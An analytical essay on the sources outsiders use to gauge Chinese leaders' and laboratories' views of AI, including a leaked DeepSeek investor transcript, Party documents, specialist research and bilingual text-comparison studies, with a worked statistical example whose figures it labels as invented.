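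The best evidence would be a dated internal order that gave a reason for withholding the older machines. If those machines entered the ranking now that LineShine has taken first place, that would suggest that the worry had been about particular sanctions or the loss of prestige, and had passed. They had not entered it by November. TOP500 (2026) reported no other big new system from China that month, but that is almost no evidence about what else China has built.

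It is even weaker evidence about AI. LineShine came only fourth on a benchmark closer to AI work, at less than half El Capitan's speed, and Goodrich told Reuters that it "would not crack the top five" if the large American cloud companies entered their machines. Most of those companies don't, so a Chinese AI data centre could be missing from the list for the same ordinary reasons as an American one. Outsiders would have to find it through chip purchases, electricity use or papers describing models trained there.

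## Leaked transcripts, delayed speeches and specialist journals

Outsiders learned about OceanLight mainly from papers and talks by specialists for other specialists. Leaked minutes, restricted Party documents and Chinese technical journals offer a similar way to check official claims about AI, because they were not mainly meant for foreigners. They were still meant for particular audiences, such as investors, superiors or the people who award grants.

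### The DeepSeek investor meeting of May 2026

In late July 2026, a 42-page PDF spread on Chinese social media. It was supposedly the transcript of a closed meeting at which Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told potential investors how he planned to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. DeepSeek did not confirm that the transcript was authentic, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026).

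姚 (2026) describes the document's obvious faults in detail in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* ("This 42-page PDF really is very 'Liang Wenfeng'"). According to the document's own notes, software transcribed a recording of 20 May and an AI then tidied up the text. The transcript does not mark who is speaking, and some names are garbled. 姚 searched for the recording but could not find it. 姚 also warned that the better a text fits a famous person's image, the less readers question it, and that a well-known way of talking is easy to imitate.

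The transcript's length suggests that something is missing. It has about 34,000 Chinese characters for a meeting of 3 hours and 44 minutes, or roughly 150 a minute, and Mandarin speakers usually say more than 200. Liang may talk slowly, and there were presumably pauses, but the AI may also have condensed what people said.

The best evidence that the text is genuine comes from a National Business Daily article, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng discuss in the closed meeting?") (李 and 温, 2026). The newspaper's reporters obtained a copy, and an unnamed institution that had invested in DeepSeek told them that the meeting took place in May and the contents were real. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) states that Bloomberg had not verified the text.

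Reports from before the leak also support it. On 22 May, two days after the date on the recording, TMTPost reported in *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) that Liang had told investors AGI research came before commercial products. In June, Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed*, described a "four-hour meeting" that people in the industry were already talking about. A forger could have read both reports, so they support the claim that the meeting took place and had this main theme, but they don't authenticate particular sentences. TMTPost also expected Alibaba to lead a funding round of 70 billion yuan. The round raised a little over 50 billion, and Alibaba was not among the investors Yicai named.

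DeepSeek's reaction is harder to interpret. Fan and Li's sources said the company had suspended its next funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports. But an unnamed DeepSeek insider called the reported pause "not credible" in 新浪科技's *交流会纪要外泄影响DeepSeek融资？* (2026). Even a confirmed pause would not show whether the transcript is genuine, since a founder might be angry about a real leak or a fake one. On balance, the transcript is probably genuine in substance but unreliable word for word.

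### Liang in public and in private

Liang rarely speaks in public. He had given only two media interviews by early 2025, according to Business Recorder's *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek*. The second, from July 2024, is available in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, based on minutes that Yicai saw, gives the most detailed account in English of what Liang said about the United States at the private meeting.

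| Subject | Public interview, July 2024 | Investor meeting, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | AGI | AGI, with products as by-products |
| Distance behind the United States | "One or two years", as people often say | 12 to 18 months |
| Main cause | Too much imitation, too little original research | Too little computing power |
| Efficiency | China's best needed about four times the computing power for the same result | DeepSeek got comparable results with about a twentieth |
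| Money | "Never been the problem" | Too little to train a model as large as the biggest in the world |

Thompson wrote that the leak "revealed" Liang's devotion to AGI, but Liang had called AGI his company's destination two years earlier. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) had also told foreigners, in an English profile of Liang, that he founded DeepSeek to advance AGI. On this point the leak matches what was already public, and neither Liang nor CGTN seems to have been hiding the goal.

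His explanation of the gap did change. In 2024 he said that Chinese companies had enough capital for innovation but lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people. In 2026 he told investors that every visible difference, including differences in talent, resulted from computing power. He may have changed his mind after DeepSeek's models became famous, but a founder also has a reason to say this to investors, because they can fund more computing power.

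The claims about efficiency deserve the same suspicion. In 2024 Liang was speaking about Chinese AI in general, and in 2026 about his own company, which may have improved a great deal. But the company thinks it is more than a year behind, so "comparable results" is a generous description.

He gave the investors some specific and unflattering figures. He said the world's largest models used about 800 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at a time, while China's used tens of billions. To train a model that large, DeepSeek would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 Huawei 950s, more than it could afford even with all the money it was raising. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Huawei had allocated it 16,000 of the 950s, which is 8 percent of the number he said it needed.

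Private claims can also mislead. The minutes describe Huawei's large 950 system as comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a single Ascend 950 delivers about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia this year. As with Ren's two claims, the difference is partly between linked systems, which the minutes compare, and single chips, which Epoch compares. Liang's own figures count four Huawei chips for every Nvidia chip. Both accounts treat production as a serious limit. But an investor who heard only that the systems were comparable would have been too optimistic about Huawei.

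Liang also told the investors that "the government won't give me a single cent" if his company ran into trouble. A state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, was among the investors in that round. ChinaTalk interprets the remark as an attempt to reassure his audience that DeepSeek would manage its money carefully, which makes it a good example of a private statement shaped for its listeners.

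Liang's most revealing remark was about export controls. According to ChinaTalk, he said bigger Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He would have been foolish to say this publicly, since it could prompt an American investigation. The remark also changes how we should read DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips, which he described mainly as a way to support the domestic industry.

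Many English readers will have missed that remark. Despite its title, The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* contains only thirteen selected questions and answers, and its publisher acknowledged that the original was more sensitive in some areas. 李 and 温 also reduced the text to ten themes and six exchanges.

### Self-improvement before robots

In the transcript, Liang also described how he expected AGI to arrive, comparing progress to a staircase. In 2025 the step was "chain of thought", in which a model reasons at length before it answers, and in 2026 it was agents. The next step would be models that keep learning after training ends. Such a model could do nearly everything people can do and develop its own successor, which Liang called a "singularity". Robots would come after that.

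ChinaTalk found that many Chinese scientists expect the reverse order, in which contact with the physical world comes first. Liang's view is closer to the one common in Silicon Valley, though he did not predict a sudden explosion. Asked whether there would be a critical point, he replied that "it has no critical point, but it is non-linear", because AI would speed up AI research. He admitted that nobody had yet found a working method for continual learning.

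According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never came up in nearly four hours. We can infer little from this about whether Liang worries about them, since the investors apparently didn't ask and he was there to raise money. But it suggests that the investors didn't see loss of control as a major risk to their investment.

None of this shows what the Chinese leadership thinks. Liang runs a private company, and his access to leaders doesn't mean that they agree with him. In January 2025 he was one of nine people who spoke at a closed symposium held by Premier Li Qiang. The next month he attended another, chaired by Xi, but the state media's readout did not quote him, as The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025) noted. Leaders could have admired DeepSeek for its cheap models and its success under American sanctions without believing any claims about the singularity.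 The state fund's investment fits that explanation too.

### Party texts that came out later

Documents written for Party officials would be better evidence of what the leadership thinks, and the best-known leaked example is Document No. 9. The Central Committee's General Office sent it to officials in April 2013 to warn them about ideology. Within weeks, some official websites had published short accounts of it, and academics were passing around a list of seven subjects they had supposedly been told not to discuss, including judicial independence and a privileged capitalist class. The full text reached foreign readers later that year.

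The full text did have seven items: Western constitutional democracy, universal values, civil society, free-market economics, Western ideas of journalism, criticism of the Party's history, and doubts about whether China's reforms were still socialist. These only partly matched the academics' list, which may have been a garbled version or a separate instruction.

The short accounts had also left out much of the reasoning. The document accused "Western anti-China forces" and dissidents at home of working to undermine the Party, and it treated demands for officials to disclose their assets as part of that effort. In public, Xi had recently said that nobody was above the constitution, which encouraged Chinese liberals to hope for reform. Anyone who read only the speech would have expected the wrong policy, although the two texts did not strictly contradict each other, since the Party could honour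 its own constitution and reject the Western kind.

In 2015 a Beijing court sentenced the journalist Gao Yu to seven years in prison for sending the document abroad. Her conviction is stronger evidence that the document is authentic than any investor could give for the Liang transcript, because a government has little reason to jail someone for leaking a text it did not write.

Xi gave a speech to new members of the Central Committee on 5 January 2013. The first official reports stressed his point that the decades before and after the reforms of 1978 should not be used to discredit each other. In April 2019 Qiushi published a much longer version, in which Xi says that capitalism will eventually die out and that China must prepare for a long period of both cooperation and struggle with capitalist countries. He also tells his audience to recognise the West's long-standing lead in the economy,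 technology and military power.

The fuller text was more hostile and more modest than the early summaries. If the same is true of speeches on AI, early summaries might leave out both blunt remarks about the United States and frank admissions about how far China has to go.

The Party still controlled what readers saw in 2019. Qiushi labelled its text as part of the speech, and outsiders have no recording to compare it with. The editors may have chosen passages that suited the trade war then under way. Party anthologies had already printed parts of the speech, so officials and scholars in China had seen some of it years before foreigners noticed it. The 2019 text is evidence both of what Xi said in 2013 and of what the Party wanted people to study in 2019, and the two are hard to separate.

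No fuller version of a speech on AI appears to have come out in this way. Xi's April 2025 speech to the Politburo would be the most useful, because its readout is vague about how far China trails. Fragments may surface first, because officials quote leaders' instructions when addressing each other, as Chen Yixin did in his September essay. A quotation missing from the readout would show something the editors had cut.

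### Technical and military writing

Specialist writing is easier to obtain. For *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined hundreds of Chinese documents to learn who in China was working towards general AI. The team described about 30 organisations, which it chose by professional standing, achievements, published research and declarations of intent, using Chinese internet sources it judged reliable.

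They found that companies had announced ambitions for general AI well before ChatGPT was released. In 2017 a national laboratory led by Baidu said it would build a research platform for general AI. In June 2021 Alibaba's research academy announced a trillion-parameter model and said it aimed to make it the world's leading general AI model.

Hannas and colleagues admitted that their list was not exhaustive and that they might have overlooked an important development in a provincial laboratory or one "hiding in plain sight". The list is a good guide to who has said they want general AI. But since a declaration of intent was one of the reasons for including an organisation, the list can't be used to estimate how common such declarations are among Chinese laboratories generally, or what share of Chinese researchers want general AI.

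They also found that, in the documents they read, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*, literally "general artificial intelligence") referred to AI with broad abilities, which might be weaker than a human, about equal or stronger. Translators often render the phrase as "AGI", so a Chinese plan to develop it may be much less ambitious than the English term suggests.

CSET researchers have also studied military writing. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and war. Chinese defence experts wrote about several technical obstacles to using AI in combat, even though the country's leaders expect it to be central to future wars. Another CSET report, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues, used purchases instead of opinions. They identified 343 contracts for AI equipment among more than 66,000 procurement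 records that the Chinese military and state defence companies published in 2020.

The journal articles are valuable because they are less boastful than the official press, but the people who write them have interests too. An officer who writes that the army lacks good data may be asking for a data centre. Editors also decide what the journals print, and a writer hoping for promotion will not contradict what the leadership has said about future war. Purchases are harder to fake because somebody has to pay for them, but public records leave out secret contracts, which are probably where the most advanced systems would appear.

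Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three senior scientists' views on the dangers of AI, mostly through Chinese-language talks and articles. Many of the talks had all-Chinese audiences and got no publicity in English, so the article considers it very unlikely that they were staged for foreigners.

Two of the three were thinking about advanced AI long before it was discussed at summits. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, wrote about machines surpassing the human brain in 2015 and has kept to his forecast that AGI will arrive around 2045. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks were unpredictable, not that they were deliberately resisting control.

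Logogram picked people who were unusually vocal about safety, so their views don't show what the average Chinese scientist thinks. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products. Huang has called for as much investment in handling risks as in development, but the academy he chairs has produced little safety research. Logogram also suspects that some scientists talk about safety to be counted among the world's far-sighted thinkers. Even when speaking to a Chinese audience, a scientist may want to impress foreigners, or colleagues who admire foreigners.

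### Are China's leaders pursuing general AI?

Two American specialists emphasized different points in interviews with Thompson in September 2026. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that Xi sees AI as a technology that can improve a huge number of industries. He argued that China's political leaders do not start from the conclusion that AGI is near, whereas American commentators treat each new result as a sign of whether it is. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics called himself an "outlier" for believing that Chinese firms are more serious about AGI and self-improving AI than most people think. He cited the stated goals of DeepSeek and Moonshot, and other laboratories' remarks on investor calls.

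Sheehan was talking mainly about leaders and Chorzempa about companies, so both can be right. The Liang transcript supports Chorzempa, but only for one company, whose public statements Chorzempa already had. Sheehan's view is also easy to exaggerate. Thompson's heading describes AI as one of China's many technological bets, but Sheehan called it "far and away the technology they care the most about".

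In a Jamestown Foundation article, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) disagrees with Sheehan more directly, arguing that the leadership wants general AI as well as AI in factories and offices, and sees each as helping the other. The article's best evidence is texts that use the term openly. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two ministries backed a new institute for general AI. The city's 2023 measures called for "exploring new paths toward AGI", including research modelled on the brain, which a government that only wanted better factory software would have little reason to fund.

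Other parts of the argument are weaker. Johnson concedes that Xi's 2018 speech to the Politburo did not use the term, but says it presupposed the ambition. He reads the 2025 session as a "tacit endorsement". He also treats a State Council plan for spreading AI through the economy as a commitment to applied AGI, but leaders who cared only about applications would have issued much the same plan. The article is also inconsistent about when the term entered national policy. It quotes "general artificial intelligence" from the State Council's 2017 plan, then says policy in 2017 and 2018 avoided the phrase.

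Local references to "general AI", even in internal files, may not mean that anyone there expects a machine as capable as a person. In 2023 Anhui province helped host a national competition for applications of general AI, which attracted more than 300 teams, and some winning projects could receive subsidies worth millions of dollars. When money and praise go to "general AI", companies have a reason to put that label on ordinary products, and local officials have a reason to report that they are supporting it.

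Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek say, in private as well as in public, that they are pursuing general AI. Parts of the state are funding research towards it. It is still unknown whether Xi and his colleagues expect general AI, or would prioritise it over other uses of AI.

How officials allocate chips would be a better test than another speech. China doesn't have enough advanced chips for everybody, so officials sometimes have to choose between a few frontier laboratories and the many factories, hospitals and local governments that also want them. An internal order reserving the best chips for the laboratories, despite significant harm to the rest of the economy, would strongly support Johnson's account. If the laboratories got no priority, Sheehan's account would be more plausible.

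## Studies that compare many official texts

Anyone arguing about what Chinese leaders think of AI can pick quotes from thousands of official texts. Some researchers limit this choice by deciding in advance which texts to collect and what to record in each one. But they lose much of the context that a close reader uses, and their results depend heavily on the rules they choose.

### What governments tell their own people

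In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked which worries about AI China and the United States share. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or type of regulation each discussed. Two of the researchers then graded the countries' agreement on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

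They left out international declarations because they wanted positions addressed to domestic audiences. This makes sense, because a text like the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which both governments signed, shows what diplomats managed to agree on.

The Chinese and American documents agreed strongly on making AI reliable and telling users how it works, and moderately on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. The Chinese documents expressed some concern about AI copying itself or evading human control, but the American ones discussed this far more. The researchers collected the documents five months before the first version of China's safety framework, so that finding is out of date.

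Chinese and American documents could also cover the same topic out of different concerns. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but it classified the subject under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. The concern in American documents was whether AI would make chemical weapons easier to build.

The weakest step is treating the remaining documents as official statements to a domestic public. Companies wrote 115 of the 241 Chinese passages. Much of the American material comes from a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues also did not formally measure how consistently they sorted the passages. They did not analyse the declarations they left out, so they could not show whether China describes AI differently abroad.

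### Changes in policy and in office work

Governments seldom announce that they have changed their position. When China ended its Zero-COVID policy in late 2022, it justified the decision by citing economic growth and social stability, so a search for public health language might have missed it. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) tried to detect such changes by comparing pairs of earlier and later directives. For each pair, experts decided whether both directives concerned the same policy and, if so, whether the later one continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed it.

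The researchers trained a language model on 1,000 pairs that experts had labelled, then had it classify pairs of AI-related directives from 1980 to 2024. Nearly all the pairs date from the last two periods:

| Period | Continues | Broadens | Narrows | Reverses | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu Jintao, 2003–2012 | 128 | 36 | 10 | 0 | 542 |
| Xi Jinping, 2013–2024 | 3,109 | 1,147 | 86 | 18 | 60,951 |

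Under Xi, expansions outnumbered restrictions by 13 to 1. Chang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI policy has not been the steady tightening that Western media often portray. But under their definitions, an "expansion" can add obligations or make requirements stricter, and a "restriction" can relax them. For example, a rule forcing AI companies to do more safety tests would count as an expansion. So the ratio shows that AI policy has grown, but it doesn't show that policy has become more permissive.

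The labels are also uncertain. Two experts who labelled 119 pairs independently agreed on 75.6 percent of them, when chance alone would have produced agreement on about 48 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses this as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

**(75.6 − 48.4) ÷ (100 − 48.4) ≈ 0.53**

The experts had most trouble judging whether a later directive continued, broadened or narrowed the earlier policy, which is the distinction that matters here. In 20 cases both experts chose one of these three labels, but they chose the same one in only 7. The trained model agreed with the expert labels about as well as the experts agreed with each other, so its labels are no more certain than theirs.

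Even a small error rate matters when real changes are so rare. If the model wrongly marked 1 percent of the unrelated Xi-era pairs as expansions, it would produce about 610 false expansions, more than half the reported total. Reversals are easier to recognise because officials usually use a word such as "repeal".

In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) looked for evidence of how officials use AI that didn't depend on what officials say about it. They ran 3,068 public documents from six Chinese and four American sources through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged almost nothing from 2021. In documents from early 2026, it classified an average of 7 percent of the Chinese text and 5 percent of the American text as AI-written. The margins of error, 2 to 12 percent and 1 to 11 percent, overlap too much to show that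 either government uses AI more.

The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI, had one of the highest Chinese scores, at 13 percent. Independent tests of Pangram on Chinese text are scarce, and its maker helped fund the study. Stock phrases alone probably don't explain the result, since official Chinese was full of them in 2021 too.

An official who lets AI draft a notice presumably thinks it writes well enough, but may have no opinion about superintelligence. The finding matters more for close reading of official texts. Pangram attributed one of the regulator's commentaries, on digital services for foreign visitors, entirely to AI. If that is right, the commentary's wording is poor evidence of anyone's careful political judgement.

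### Different versions for different readers

The Party has long held that Chinese and foreign audiences are fundamentally different, a principle known as "distinction between inside and outside" (内外有别). According to China Media Project's *The CMP Dictionary*, the principle guided official messaging after 1949 and meant that propaganda for foreigners had to suit their cultures and habits.

Peer-reviewed research on the 2018–2020 trade war suggests that the principle still applied. In *Exploring China's Digitalization of Public Diplomacy on Weibo and Twitter*, Huang and Wang (2021) compared the foreign ministry's posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform, with its diplomats' posts on Twitter, which China blocks. They chose five events and collected relevant posts from the day before each event to the day after, for a total of 20 Weibo posts and 263 tweets.

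The ministry sounded tougher at home. When Washington put 28 Chinese organisations on a trade blacklist over Xinjiang, the ministry called this "a flagrant interference in China's internal affairs" on Weibo. On Twitter, diplomats shared cheerful posts about Xinjiang's modernisation. The embassy in Washington was a partial exception. It first tweeted criticism much like the ministry's, then softened its tone. Twenty posts is a small sample, and Huang and Wang judged tone by interpreting examples, not by counting tough and soft posts.

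Cheng's Princeton thesis, *Mixed Messages* (2025), compares nearly a million articles from the home and overseas editions of China Daily. Cheng used programs to sort the articles by topic and measure how favourably they described people. The home edition left out bribery convictions of senior officials and was much more negative than the overseas edition about Western and Taiwanese politicians. Comparing editions of one newspaper avoids many differences between outlets, but China Daily is an English-language paper, so even its home edition doesn't show what most Chinese people read. The weakest step in the thesis is inferring the government's aims from these differences.

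*China's Message Machine* (2020) also found, using automatic coding, that Xinhua adjusted its messages for different audiences between 2015 and 2020. Wu's *Constructing Imagined Communities*, a student project on the 2019 Hong Kong protests, found that state media used more nationalist language on Weibo than in posts for foreigners, but that the difference was smaller when the overseas readers spoke Chinese. "Foreign audience" may therefore be too broad a category.

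Editors also have plenty of room to shape what foreigners read by choosing which articles to carry in English, even without changing the text. Bailey counted 54,000 articles mentioning the United States in the Chinese edition of People's Daily from 2010 to 2017, but only 8,200 in the English one.

Studies that compare Chinese and English versions of the same text are rare. In the Leiden dissertation *Microblogging and Media Policy in China*, Nie (2019) compared Xinhua's Chinese and English social media messages about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. No published study appears to do this systematically for official texts on AI.

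Messages vary within China too. In *Converging Discourse, Diverging Audiences*, a University of Chicago thesis, Jiang (2025) compared the state broadcaster CCTV, People's Daily and government work reports from 2007 to 2022. Jiang expected People's Daily and the reports, which officials read, to resemble each other more than either resembled CCTV. For each keyword, Jiang used a program to find the 100 words that each source used in the most similar contexts, then measured how much the lists overlapped.

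On economic subjects, the newspaper scored 0.084 with the reports and 0.065 with television. Ignoring the extra weight that Jiang gave to highly ranked words, this means that the newspaper's list of 100 words shared about 15 with the reports' list and about 12 with television's. On political subjects, the newspaper was closest to television, contrary to the expectation.

All three sources became more alike in 2009 and 2020, which Jiang interprets as a common message during a crisis. But in a pandemic they would all have discussed hospitals and infections anyway. Jiang's weakest step is attributing differences between the sources to their audiences, since a work report and a news bulletin are different kinds of text whoever reads them. Jiang also took the keywords from only four months of People's Daily.

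### A comparison from start to finish

A researcher might ask whether official Chinese texts describe dangerous AI capabilities more often than their English counterparts. Chen Yixin's essay suggests that they do, since China Daily's account left out the names of the two American models, but one essay may be an exception. The figures below are invented.

The researcher first lists every event in a year that produced an official text on AI, such as a speech, a new standard or a minister's essay. For each event, the researcher pairs the Chinese text with the official English account that appeared within three days, which gives 60 pairs. Pairing by event is necessary because outlets for foreigners often cover different subjects from domestic ones. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of state media, Russian and Ukrainian outlets covered many of the same topics in their own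 languages but differed much more in English.

The researcher next writes a rule for coding the texts. A text counts if it says that an existing AI system can do something dangerous. "AI can already find software flaws in bulk" counts, while "AI may one day escape control" doesn't. Two people who know both languages apply the rule separately to the originals, and the researcher measures how often they agree. The two coders also record harmless details, such as the names of Chinese institutions. If the English versions omit these details as often as they omit the claims about dangerous abilities, the editors were probably only saving space.

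| | English makes the claim | English does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese makes the claim** | 20 | 12 |
| **Chinese does not** | 2 | 26 |

The claim appears in 32 of the 60 Chinese texts (53 percent) and 22 of the English ones (37 percent). To test whether chance could explain the difference, the researcher looks only at the 14 pairs whose versions differ. If the audience made no difference, the claim would be equally likely to be missing from either version, like heads or tails on a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, is:

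**2 × (91 + 14 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁴ ≈ 1.3 percent**

Chance is therefore a poor explanation if the pairs are independent, but in Chinese official writing they often aren't. Atkinson and O'Bryan left out one of the regulator's news channels because it mostly carried Xi's speeches, which appear word for word on every ministry's website. Suppose six of the 12 Chinese texts repeat the same sentence from Xi, and the English editors cut it each time. Those six pairs then count as one observation, the split becomes 7 to 2, and the probability rises to 18 percent, which is too high for the researcher to rule out chance.

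### Errors from translation and automatic coding

*Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". Translating all the texts into English by machine and coding them with a program would be quicker, but a count of those two words would then partly measure how the translation program renders *anquan*.

Huang and Wang used Google Translate for languages they could not read, including Japanese. Their translation of one Japanese tweet calls Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, "Secretary of State and Foreign Affairs Secretary". A human reader would notice the mistake, but a program counting references to American officials might include him.

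Programs also miss matching texts. *Spotting Information biases in Chinese and Western Media* (2017) used machine translation to match Chinese news with Western reports. The researchers then checked 200 Western articles about China that seemed to have no Chinese equivalent and found that 12 did have one. At that rate, 6 percent of apparent omissions would be matching errors.

False information in the instructions can skew an automatic classifier's results. Chang and colleagues tested four leading models from 2025 and wrongly told them that about 90 percent of the pairs shared a topic. All four then labelled at least 95 percent as related, while the experts had labelled only 73 percent that way. Newer models may do better, but researchers still have to check their output against human labels.

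The most serious problem arises when a classifier is better in one language than the other. Suppose 40 percent of texts in each language make a dangerous-capability claim, but the classifier detects 90 percent of these claims in Chinese and only 70 percent in English. It will report rates of 36 and 28 percent. With 2,000 texts in each language, the difference would be highly statistically significant, even though it came entirely from the classifier. Collecting more texts would make the false result look more certain.

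This is a realistic worry for politically sensitive subjects. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek's chat model performed significantly worse in English than in Chinese on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. The researchers suggested that its developers might have trained it to promote Beijing's views to foreigners, but they couldn't rule out other causes. Anyone using such a model to compare propaganda across languages should hand-code a sample in each language and report the model's error rate for each.

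### Tailoring and belief

Even a perfect comparison of Chinese and English texts would not show which version officials believe. The Chinese texts could be more alarming because officials tone down a real fear when writing for foreigners, or because they exaggerate a doubtful one at home to win a larger budget.

Agreement is just as hard to interpret. Officials may repeat a claim to everyone because they believe it or because a central office supplied the wording. During one event that Huang and Wang studied, 12 Twitter accounts sent 34 tweets in four languages about Xi's speech and his meeting with Trump. The tweets were fragments of long texts that the ministry had posted on Weibo, so their agreement shows that they had a common source but doesn't show what the diplomats thought.

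An average is also weak evidence about a particular text. If English versions usually tone down warnings about AI, one that keeps a warning in full is worth examining closely. The editors may have wanted foreigners to see the warning, or they may have been translating a speech by Xi that they did not dare to cut.
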